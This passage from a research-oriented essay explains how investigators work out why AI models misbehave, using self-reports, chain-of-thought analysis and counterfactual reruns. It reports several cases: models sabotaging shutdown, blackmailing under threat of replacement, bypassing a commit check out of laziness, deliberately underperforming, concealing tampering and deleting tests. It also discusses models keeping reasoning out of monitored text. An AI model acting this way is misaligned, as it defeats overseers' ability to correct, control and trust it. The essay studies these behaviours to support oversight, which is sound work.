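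Lindsey tested this by inserting concepts into Claude models. Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

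The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have detected the injection by reading its own text. Adding the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, which rules out a general push towards agreement.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it did something. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into the activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Inserting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The answer therefore depended partly on earlier activations, which Sarkar assumes the model cannot access.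 But when the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a story about why bread had come to mind, so an answer can draw on a real earlier state and still give an invented reason.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how detection works inside an open model, Gemma3-27B. Some features respond to the injected pattern and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can correctly report that something is unusual but misidentify it.

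The researchers also removed a direction associated with refusing requests from the model's activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This fits their earlier suspicion that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states.

Ferrara found no such ability in eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether something had altered its computation. Across all the paired trials, a model's answers would have distinguished the altered run from the unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a simple classifier could detect the change from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned for the task got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs right.

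Model size may explain the difference between these results, since Gemma3-27B is larger than any of Ferrara's models and the most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's tests. Ferrara also made different changes and asked different questions. Lindsey reports that even the best models usually failed.

### Reports about general tendencies

A model might describe its usual behaviour well without being able to explain a single output. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally good at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey, who summarises the dispute, thinks that a model has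 privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but that these results do not show that it inspects its own processing.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, without showing them examples of their own behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of training, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

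The corrective training improved the self-ratings more than the behaviour. For the models trained on trivia, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the measured score uses the worst of ten replies. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the training had worked. The ratings also may not involve introspection. Training could give a model a villainous character that calls itself harmful, as a villain in a novel might.

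Random preferences make this kind of borrowing much harder. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes, including noise and price, and the training data contained only the choices. The researchers then asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights its choices implied.

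Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its stated weights and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models also learned to choose well but never described their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they chose.

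Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. If this holds outside this narrow setting, investigators could check whether a report draws on the components behind the choice without already knowing the true answer.

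### Training models to explain themselves

Some researchers have tried to train models to report accurately on themselves. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this, it correctly predicted what it would answer without the hint 90.6% of the time, up from 35.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, correctly predicted Qwen's answers 71.6% of the time. The gap suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself, although Song and colleagues' point about similarity applies here too.

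Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model might learn to describe how it used to behave. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on explanations of its original behaviour. They also trained it to keep its behaviour close to the original, but it still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the explanations it was trained on described the old behaviour.

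They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the constraint on behaviour, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Explanations can therefore come to share internal mechanisms with the behaviour they describe, but not automatically.

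For auditing, a developer needs models to report behaviours that nobody has thought to ask about. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of copies of a model, each deliberately trained to have a different unusual behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had been trained to have concerning behaviours and not to confess them. An automated investigator using the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

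The adapter was much less successful at revealing the aim behind a set of behaviours. One model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores replies during reinforcement learning. Across 100 questions, it reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it. It never stated the hidden aim that connected them all, which was to get high scores.

### When an answer counts as evidence

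A self-report is evidence for a cause only if the model would have been less likely to give it without that cause. In terms of odds,

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer if the cause is present) / P(answer if it is absent)

Claude would probably describe the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 however it had added the numbers. Its account therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence about the method it used.

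A model's admission can be much stronger evidence than its denial. Before the change to its refusal direction, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" from the model is strong evidence of one, but a "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. Other admissions are weaker evidence. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that secretly underperformed on purpose, the adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that did not do this. One such claim would raise the probability of deliberate underperformance from 50% to about 68%.

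For most real incidents, nobody knows these rates. Investigators can estimate them by asking models with similar planted behaviours the same questions, though these estimates may not hold for behaviour that arose by accident.

Suppose the coding assistant says that it deleted the refund test because the test was obsolete. The assistant might well give this respectable reason even if it had treated the test as an obstacle, so the answer barely helps to decide which explanation is true. The programmer can still use it as a hypothesis, and check whether the refund policy has changed or rerun the episode with a note that the test is current. An answer is more useful if it points to something the programmer had overlooked, such as an old instruction to clear out unused files, because the programmer can check the transcript for that instruction.

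Sarkar thinks such answers can also serve as arguments that help a user judge the output. If the policy really has changed, deleting the test may have been justified, whatever caused the assistant to do it.

Repeating the question shows how stable the answer is, but a model can give the same confabulated answer each time. Varying the wording and timing of the question is more informative, since both changed the answers in AISI's experiment. The question should also not suggest a reason, because a model asked whether the test was in the way may simply agree.

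Some self-reports deserve no weight as evidence about the cause, such as a denial from a model trained to deny the behaviour. The same is true of an explanation from a different model, or from the same model working only from a summary, because neither has access to the activations behind the original action. Such an explanation is a guess, and investigators should test it as one.

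## Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the chain of thought can be part of the cause of the action, unlike a later answer to "Why did you delete it?" Suppose the coding assistant writes "The refund test is the only thing blocking the release" and then writes the delete command. That sentence is part of the input the model uses to generate the command.

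Models write out their reasoning because they can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this chain of thought to the notes people make while solving a hard maths problem.

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because the model settled on its answer before writing anything, which makes the reasoning a rationalisation. The reasoning may also contribute to the answer but leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers can check for rationalisation by altering the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same with half of the reasoning missing, the model probably did not need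 that half.

Even so, the reasoning can reveal more than the model tells its user. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act to preserve themselves, found signs of self-preservation in 79 of 230 episodes with the model gpt-oss-120b. In 35 of these, the model's reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of the 35.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers often use planted hints to check chains of thought for omissions, as they do with self-reports. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours another option, chosen at random. The researchers keep the cases where the model switches to the professor's option and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

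In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained to reason at length could also follow a hint without mentioning it. The hints included the professor's opinion, invented metadata listing the correct answer, and the code of a supposed grading function that accepted only one option.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model may also mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning, so checking the text for a mention can mislead in both directions.

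Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how an unmentioned hint affects a model's answer in *Thought Branches*. They collected 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint and had it continue from the first sentence of that chain of thought, then from the first two sentences, and so on, 100 times at each length.

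After the hint had been removed, the model still gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the old reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before a correction, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, and these small changes add up. The written reasoning helped cause the wrong answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

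### When a task needs written reasoning

A model can use the professor's hint without writing any steps, so it has little reason to mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that the reasoning should be much more informative when a model needs it to do the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models always failed and whose answers were hard to guess. It then supplied 131 clues of varying difficulty. For one clue, the model had to solve a puzzle in an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta, then add 4 to get the answer.

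METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required models to acknowledge using the clue, which they often failed to do. The relaxed one required them only to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

METR gave a second model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to detect whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that hadn't used a clue. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without any written reasoning. But METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR also told the second model what kind of behaviour to look for.

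A test by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), reported in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, shows that the argument needs to be narrower. They asked models to diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so it could not have been rationalising a diagnosis it had already reached. They then removed one fact at a time from the record and sampled at least 1,000 new chains of thought to see how often the diagnosis changed.

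From these rates they calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced, using the same formula as Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, not counting places where it only repeated the fact from the record.

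Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model did the difficult work in writing and took the patient's sex into account only at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact and cut it off where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then inserted the fact into the record, kept the reasoning and its activations fixed, and measured how the probability of the diagnosis changed. The change was about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, as it had with the nudges in Macar and colleagues' experiment.

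The two results are compatible. METR's harder clues took several steps to work out, and those steps appeared in the text. A model doesn't have to work out a patient's sex, which can slightly bias many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible once the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, though they have not tested this, and their largest model had only 31 billion parameters. In the refund case, the reasoning would probably show traces of a complicated plan to hide the deletion, but might not show a slight preference for a clean result.

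### Replacing one sentence

Resampling means drawing many continuations from the same point to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to find out which sentences in a chain of thought matter. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place. They generated another 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote something new there. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, and compared the outcomes:

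importance = Σ_a P_without(a) · ln(P_without(a) / P_with(a))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *a* and is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. If the assistant deletes the refund test in 60% of continuations with the sentence about the release and in 20% without it, the importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A simpler method, stopping the model after each sentence and asking for an answer, makes the calculations look most important. But it doesn't account for the influence of a much earlier plan, which may have made a calculation almost inevitable.

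An investigator could also write a replacement sentence by hand, but models often ignore such edits or quickly correct them. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains of thought barely changed the blackmail rate. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail. A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the idea it expresses does not matter.

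### Self-preservation and blackmail

In the blackmail experiments, a model facing replacement learns about a man's affair and can threaten to expose it. Some models make the threat after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to state a motive. *SurvAIval* found a matching correlation between reasoning and behaviour in its own scenarios. When a model's reasoning considered its survival and did not reject it as a reason, a separate judge found self-preservation in 59% to 73% of episodes, depending on the model. When the reasoning rejected it, the figure was 14% to 20%. This correlation cannot show whether the reasoning caused the behaviour or only accompanied it.

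Macar and colleagues tested this by resampling. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Models often repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers counted how many times they had to resample before the idea no longer reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts.

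Removing the declarations about survival from the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the outcome, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. A fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to 57% would correspond to an importance of about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the declarations work more like rationalisations than causes, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and planning to use it.

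The result is strong evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because the prompt still described the threat of replacement in every continuation, and the model could respond to that threat without writing about survival. Testing whether the threat itself matters requires changing the scenario.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

By late 2026, models could do more without writing their reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of AISI's tests measured the hardest maths problems that models could solve without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition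 student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without a chain of thought to pretraining. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, were better at this kind of reasoning. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

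Developers lower perplexity to make their models more capable, so this trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. The trend also weakens METR's argument over time, because a clue that one model has to work out in writing may be simple enough for its successor to use without writing about it.

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. Similarly, in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

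### A source of hypotheses

An investigator can test a proposed cause without trusting the chain of thought, by resampling or by editing the prompt or environment, but someone has to propose the cause first. A detector like METR's can determine whether a model used a clue because METR already knew to look for clues. An investigator trying to explain why a model deleted a test would still have to work out what to look for, even with a detector that never made a mistake.

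A model's reasoning can suggest questions that nobody would otherwise think to ask. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 showed self-preservation in 67 episodes, and in 47 of them its reasoning was mostly about the users who depended on it. An investigator who assumed that the model was protecting itself might vary only the threat to the model. After reading the reasoning, the investigator would also test a version in which the users have another service to turn to. This test is useful even if nothing changes, but if self-preservation becomes rare, concern for users was probably part of the cause.

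Written reasoning helps explain an incident mainly by suggesting hypotheses to test, and it can do this even when it is unfaithful. A false lead wastes some reruns, but that is better than never testing the real cause because nobody thought of it. Some tools for reading activations, such as natural language autoencoders, can also suggest hypotheses, and investigators will need them more as models write down less of their reasoning.

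## Rerunning an episode with one thing changed

If the coding assistant's reasoning mentions the release, an investigator can remove the release from the prompt and check whether the assistant then keeps the refund test. Such a counterfactual rerun needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so it also works on commercial models whose developers keep these secret. Anthropic has used the results of reruns as the correct answers when testing tools that read a model's internal activity.

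### From an incident to a comparison of rates

The investigator first saves what is needed to restart the episode, which means the transcript up to the chosen moment and a copy of the files as they stood then. Rerunning the episode unchanged shows how often the behaviour occurs. Reading those runs usually suggests several explanations, and the investigator works out what each one predicts if some detail of the prompt or the environment changes. The most useful changes are those on which the explanations disagree. For the refund test they might be these:

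| Change | Prediction if the assistant saw the test as an obstacle | Prediction if it thought the test was obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note that the test is current | Little change | Deletions nearly stop |
| Say that the release can go out with one failing test | Deletions fall sharply | Little change |

The investigator then makes one change, runs the episode many times with and without it, and compares the rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p1 and p0 at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

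n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

runs. The invented fall from 60% to 15% would take about 15 runs per condition. If a behaviour occurs in 13% of runs and the change halves it, the investigator needs about 320.

A long agent transcript has hundreds of places where a change could be made. Restarting the unedited episode from different points can help narrow them down. If restarting just before the second test failure leads to a deletion in 10% of runs, and restarting just after it leads to one in 55%, the second failure is a good place to try a change.

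Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, automate the search. They show the model a saved transcript one step at a time and record how probable the final action becomes after each step. Within the steps that raise the probability most, they score every sentence *s*:

drop(s) = ln P(action | context) − ln P(action | context without s)

hold(s) = ln P(action | s alone) − ln P(action | context)

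A sentence has a high drop score if the action depends on it, and a high hold score if it is almost enough by itself to produce the action. In one of the eight test episodes, an assistant told to encourage extreme frugality recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. The method takes little compute because it needs no new runs. But it measures the probability of only one exact wording of the action, and because it removes one sentence at a time, it can miss causes that are each sufficient on their own.

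### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

*Model Incrimination*, by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, uses reruns to study six environments in which models do something alarming. Singh and Kroiz are the Aditya and Gerson who studied the funding email. The four researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. They first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them mainly by changing the environment. Nobody knows what causes the behaviour in these environments, so they judge explanations by whether independent experiments agree.

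In one environment, Kimi K2 Thinking has to add a check that blocks any commit (a saved set of changes) containing type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. It then has to commit a small file. The code already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks the model's own commit. The model can either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting round the check. It got round the check in 13% of runs, often after writing something like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

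The investigators first tested whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. Workarounds became gradually rarer as the number of errors fell, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. If it had wrongly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

Neither test is decisive by itself. A model that struggled to keep track of a long series of repairs would also take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors. The third-person answers show that Kimi could work out what the user wanted, but it may not have done so during the task. Mythos 5, for example, gave sensible answers about harm and attacked anyway. Laziness is the best explanation because it fits both tests and the written reasoning.

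They then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would object. They let it choose whether a reviewer would see a narrow portion of its work, which would leave out the workaround, or a broad one, which would reveal it. A model hiding a violation should choose the narrow option more often after a workaround than after an honest repair, but Kimi did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that the test might have missed a knowing violation because Kimi recognised that it was being tested, found the choice confusing, or was willing to cut corners but not to cover it up.

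In another of the six environments, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment. The explanation was even more innocent here, since in many runs R1 had taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform, though its behaviour looked like an attempt to influence its own future.

### Disabled shutdown mechanisms

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would be shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when Palisade told them to allow the shutdown.

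This could be self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a conflict between instructions. The user had also asked for answers to all the problems, which a model cannot give if it accepts the shutdown. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. When the model requests its third problem, it is told that its next request will shut down the machine. They ran each version of the environment 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately.

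| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not all sabotage, because saving its work or trying to submit early also counted as non-compliance. The warning about replacement changed nothing, although it should have provoked a survival drive if the model had a strong one. Moving the shutdown to the end removed the conflict between instructions, and Gemini then complied every time. The prompts that worked on Gemini also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Even with no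 failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Palisade had already tried to remove the ambiguity by telling models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. They take this as further evidence that wording matters a great deal. But most people would find Palisade's instruction clear, so "ambiguity" has to include cases where a model gives too little weight to a clear instruction.

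Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and both teams agree that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. Palisade maintained that telling models to prioritise shutdown does not eliminate resistance in every model. A reader who modified Palisade's prompts found that telling models they would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance.

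The teams agree on the cause, but there is still disagreement about how worrying the behaviour is. A critic of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* argued in the comments that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people have long feared, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. One of the investigators replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from context to context, because developers can add a rule that overrides the prompt's goal. The critic doubted that developers could write such rules for every harmful shortcut.

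The investigator conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance, because the model did not know what the user intended. When the model was instructed in advance to comply, 89% of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes another limit of such tests. In Palisade's later experiments, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, but resisting did no significant harm, so the results reveal little about what these models would do if resisting were seriously harmful.

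### Blackmail without one instruction

Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. Their prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, and without it in 18%. Tian and Pearl's formula gives a range for the probability that the instruction was necessary when blackmail occurred:

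(0.86 − 0.18) / 0.86 ≈ 0.79 ≤ necessity ≤ (1 − 0.18) / 0.86 ≈ 0.95

At least 79% of the blackmail in runs with the instruction would therefore not have happened without it, and at least 5% would have happened anyway.

The threat of deletion may still have mattered. The instruction directs the model's attention to its own future, so it may have had a large effect only because the prompt also contained a threat. Removing the threat but keeping the instruction might reduce the rate just as much.

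In a related test from its original blackmail experiments, Anthropic used models that had no explicit goal and whose replacement had the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. The researchers tentatively attributed this to a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in these tests.

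### Changing many factors at once

Rerunning one scenario cannot show whether a cause matters in others. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, looked for causes that matter across many scenarios. For AISI, they built 11 environments in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

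They varied 12 factors independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, or human review of its actions. The other six included explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date of the scenario and irrelevant filler text. With more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, they fitted a logistic regression:

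ln(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)

Here *F_1* to *F_12* are the settings of the factors, each *c* is the estimated effect of a setting, and *b* is a baseline for the model and environment. When we work with odds, a rise from 1% to 5% counts as a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic and non-strategic factors had about equal influence overall, though the share explained by strategic factors ranged from about 30% to 70% for individual models. The most influential strategic factors were giving the model a goal and creating a conflict with the humans' goals. Each multiplied the odds by about 1.5, enough to raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently or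 consulting humans, also had large effects. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflict, but strategic factors as a group did not become more important with capability.

UK AISI concludes that earlier one-off examples of such behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. It also warns that the even split depends on which factors the researchers chose. The results do not show why goal conflict matters. The model might be pursuing its goal against the humans, or the conflict might only draw its attention to the opportunity.

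Järviniemi and colleagues' first environments usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. This kind of adjustment can bias later comparisons. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no special importance, because the researcher selected a version that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat in it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tried out their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. For the same reason, interpreting a test result requires knowing how the test was developed. Palisade says that it found shutdown resistance on roughly the second thing it tried, which makes selection a less likely explanation of the result.

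### How an edit can mislead

The regression adds up the separate effects of the factors, so it can understate the effect of a factor that matters only in certain combinations. Aditya and Gerson found that the company's country was such a factor in their funding-email study. When they moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden and changed nothing else, the rate at which Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance fell only from 65% to 59%. After they removed several other reasons to disclose, including signs that the email misrepresented the company, the same move reduced the rate from 19% to 3%.

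An edit can also leave part of the supposed cause in place. Aditya and Gerson tried to remove the ethically charged material by replacing the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles. To check whether this had worked, they made the model justify its changes to the email. References to human rights disappeared, but 26% of the justifications still cited ethical concerns, down from 84%. The fall in disclosures from 65% to 35% may therefore understate how much ethical concerns mattered.

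Some edits change more than the investigator intended. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini that the shutdown took precedence, they also told it to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this second clarification. The versions that left out the advance instruction or moved the shutdown to the end do not have this problem.

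A control can rule out some misunderstandings. In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, DeepSeek R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself that had made an evaluation too easy so that nobody would use the model for autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It evidently understood that the question covered the note, because it concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had done it for fun.

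The concealment rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead of an earlier copy of R1. R1 expressed doubt about the two notes at similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence against the explanation that it trusted its own notes more. The investigators concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that environments can be contrived in many ways. In the funding-email study, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in runs where it mentioned a possible test and in runs where it didn't. This is reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down. It is less of a problem if a model notices that a scenario is artificial than if it knows what the test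 measures, because it needs to know what is measured to adjust its behaviour to the test.

When a prediction fails, the hypothesis may be wrong or the test may be too weak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Kimi's choice of review scope would have revealed a knowing violation if there had been one. Seeing no cover-up then multiplies the odds of a knowing violation by only 0.7, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 41%. An investigator can measure the test's sensitivity by running it on a model known to cover up its violations. Without such a control, a failed prediction should change the investigator's mind much less than a successful one that did not also follow from rival hypotheses.

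The main results on R1's deliberate underperformance also held for o3, but Aditya and Gerson were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought. After a critic objected that confusion did not fully explain o3's behaviour, they agreed that they had worded their conclusion too strongly.

### Incidents that nobody can rerun

Most of these experiments start from scenarios that the researchers built and can restart at will. A real incident may have involved files on a programmer's machine that have since changed and websites that no longer return the same pages. To rerun it, the company must have saved at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. It also needs the same version of the model and the instructions and tool settings used at the time.

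Records of large incidents tend to have gaps. In METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, but their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

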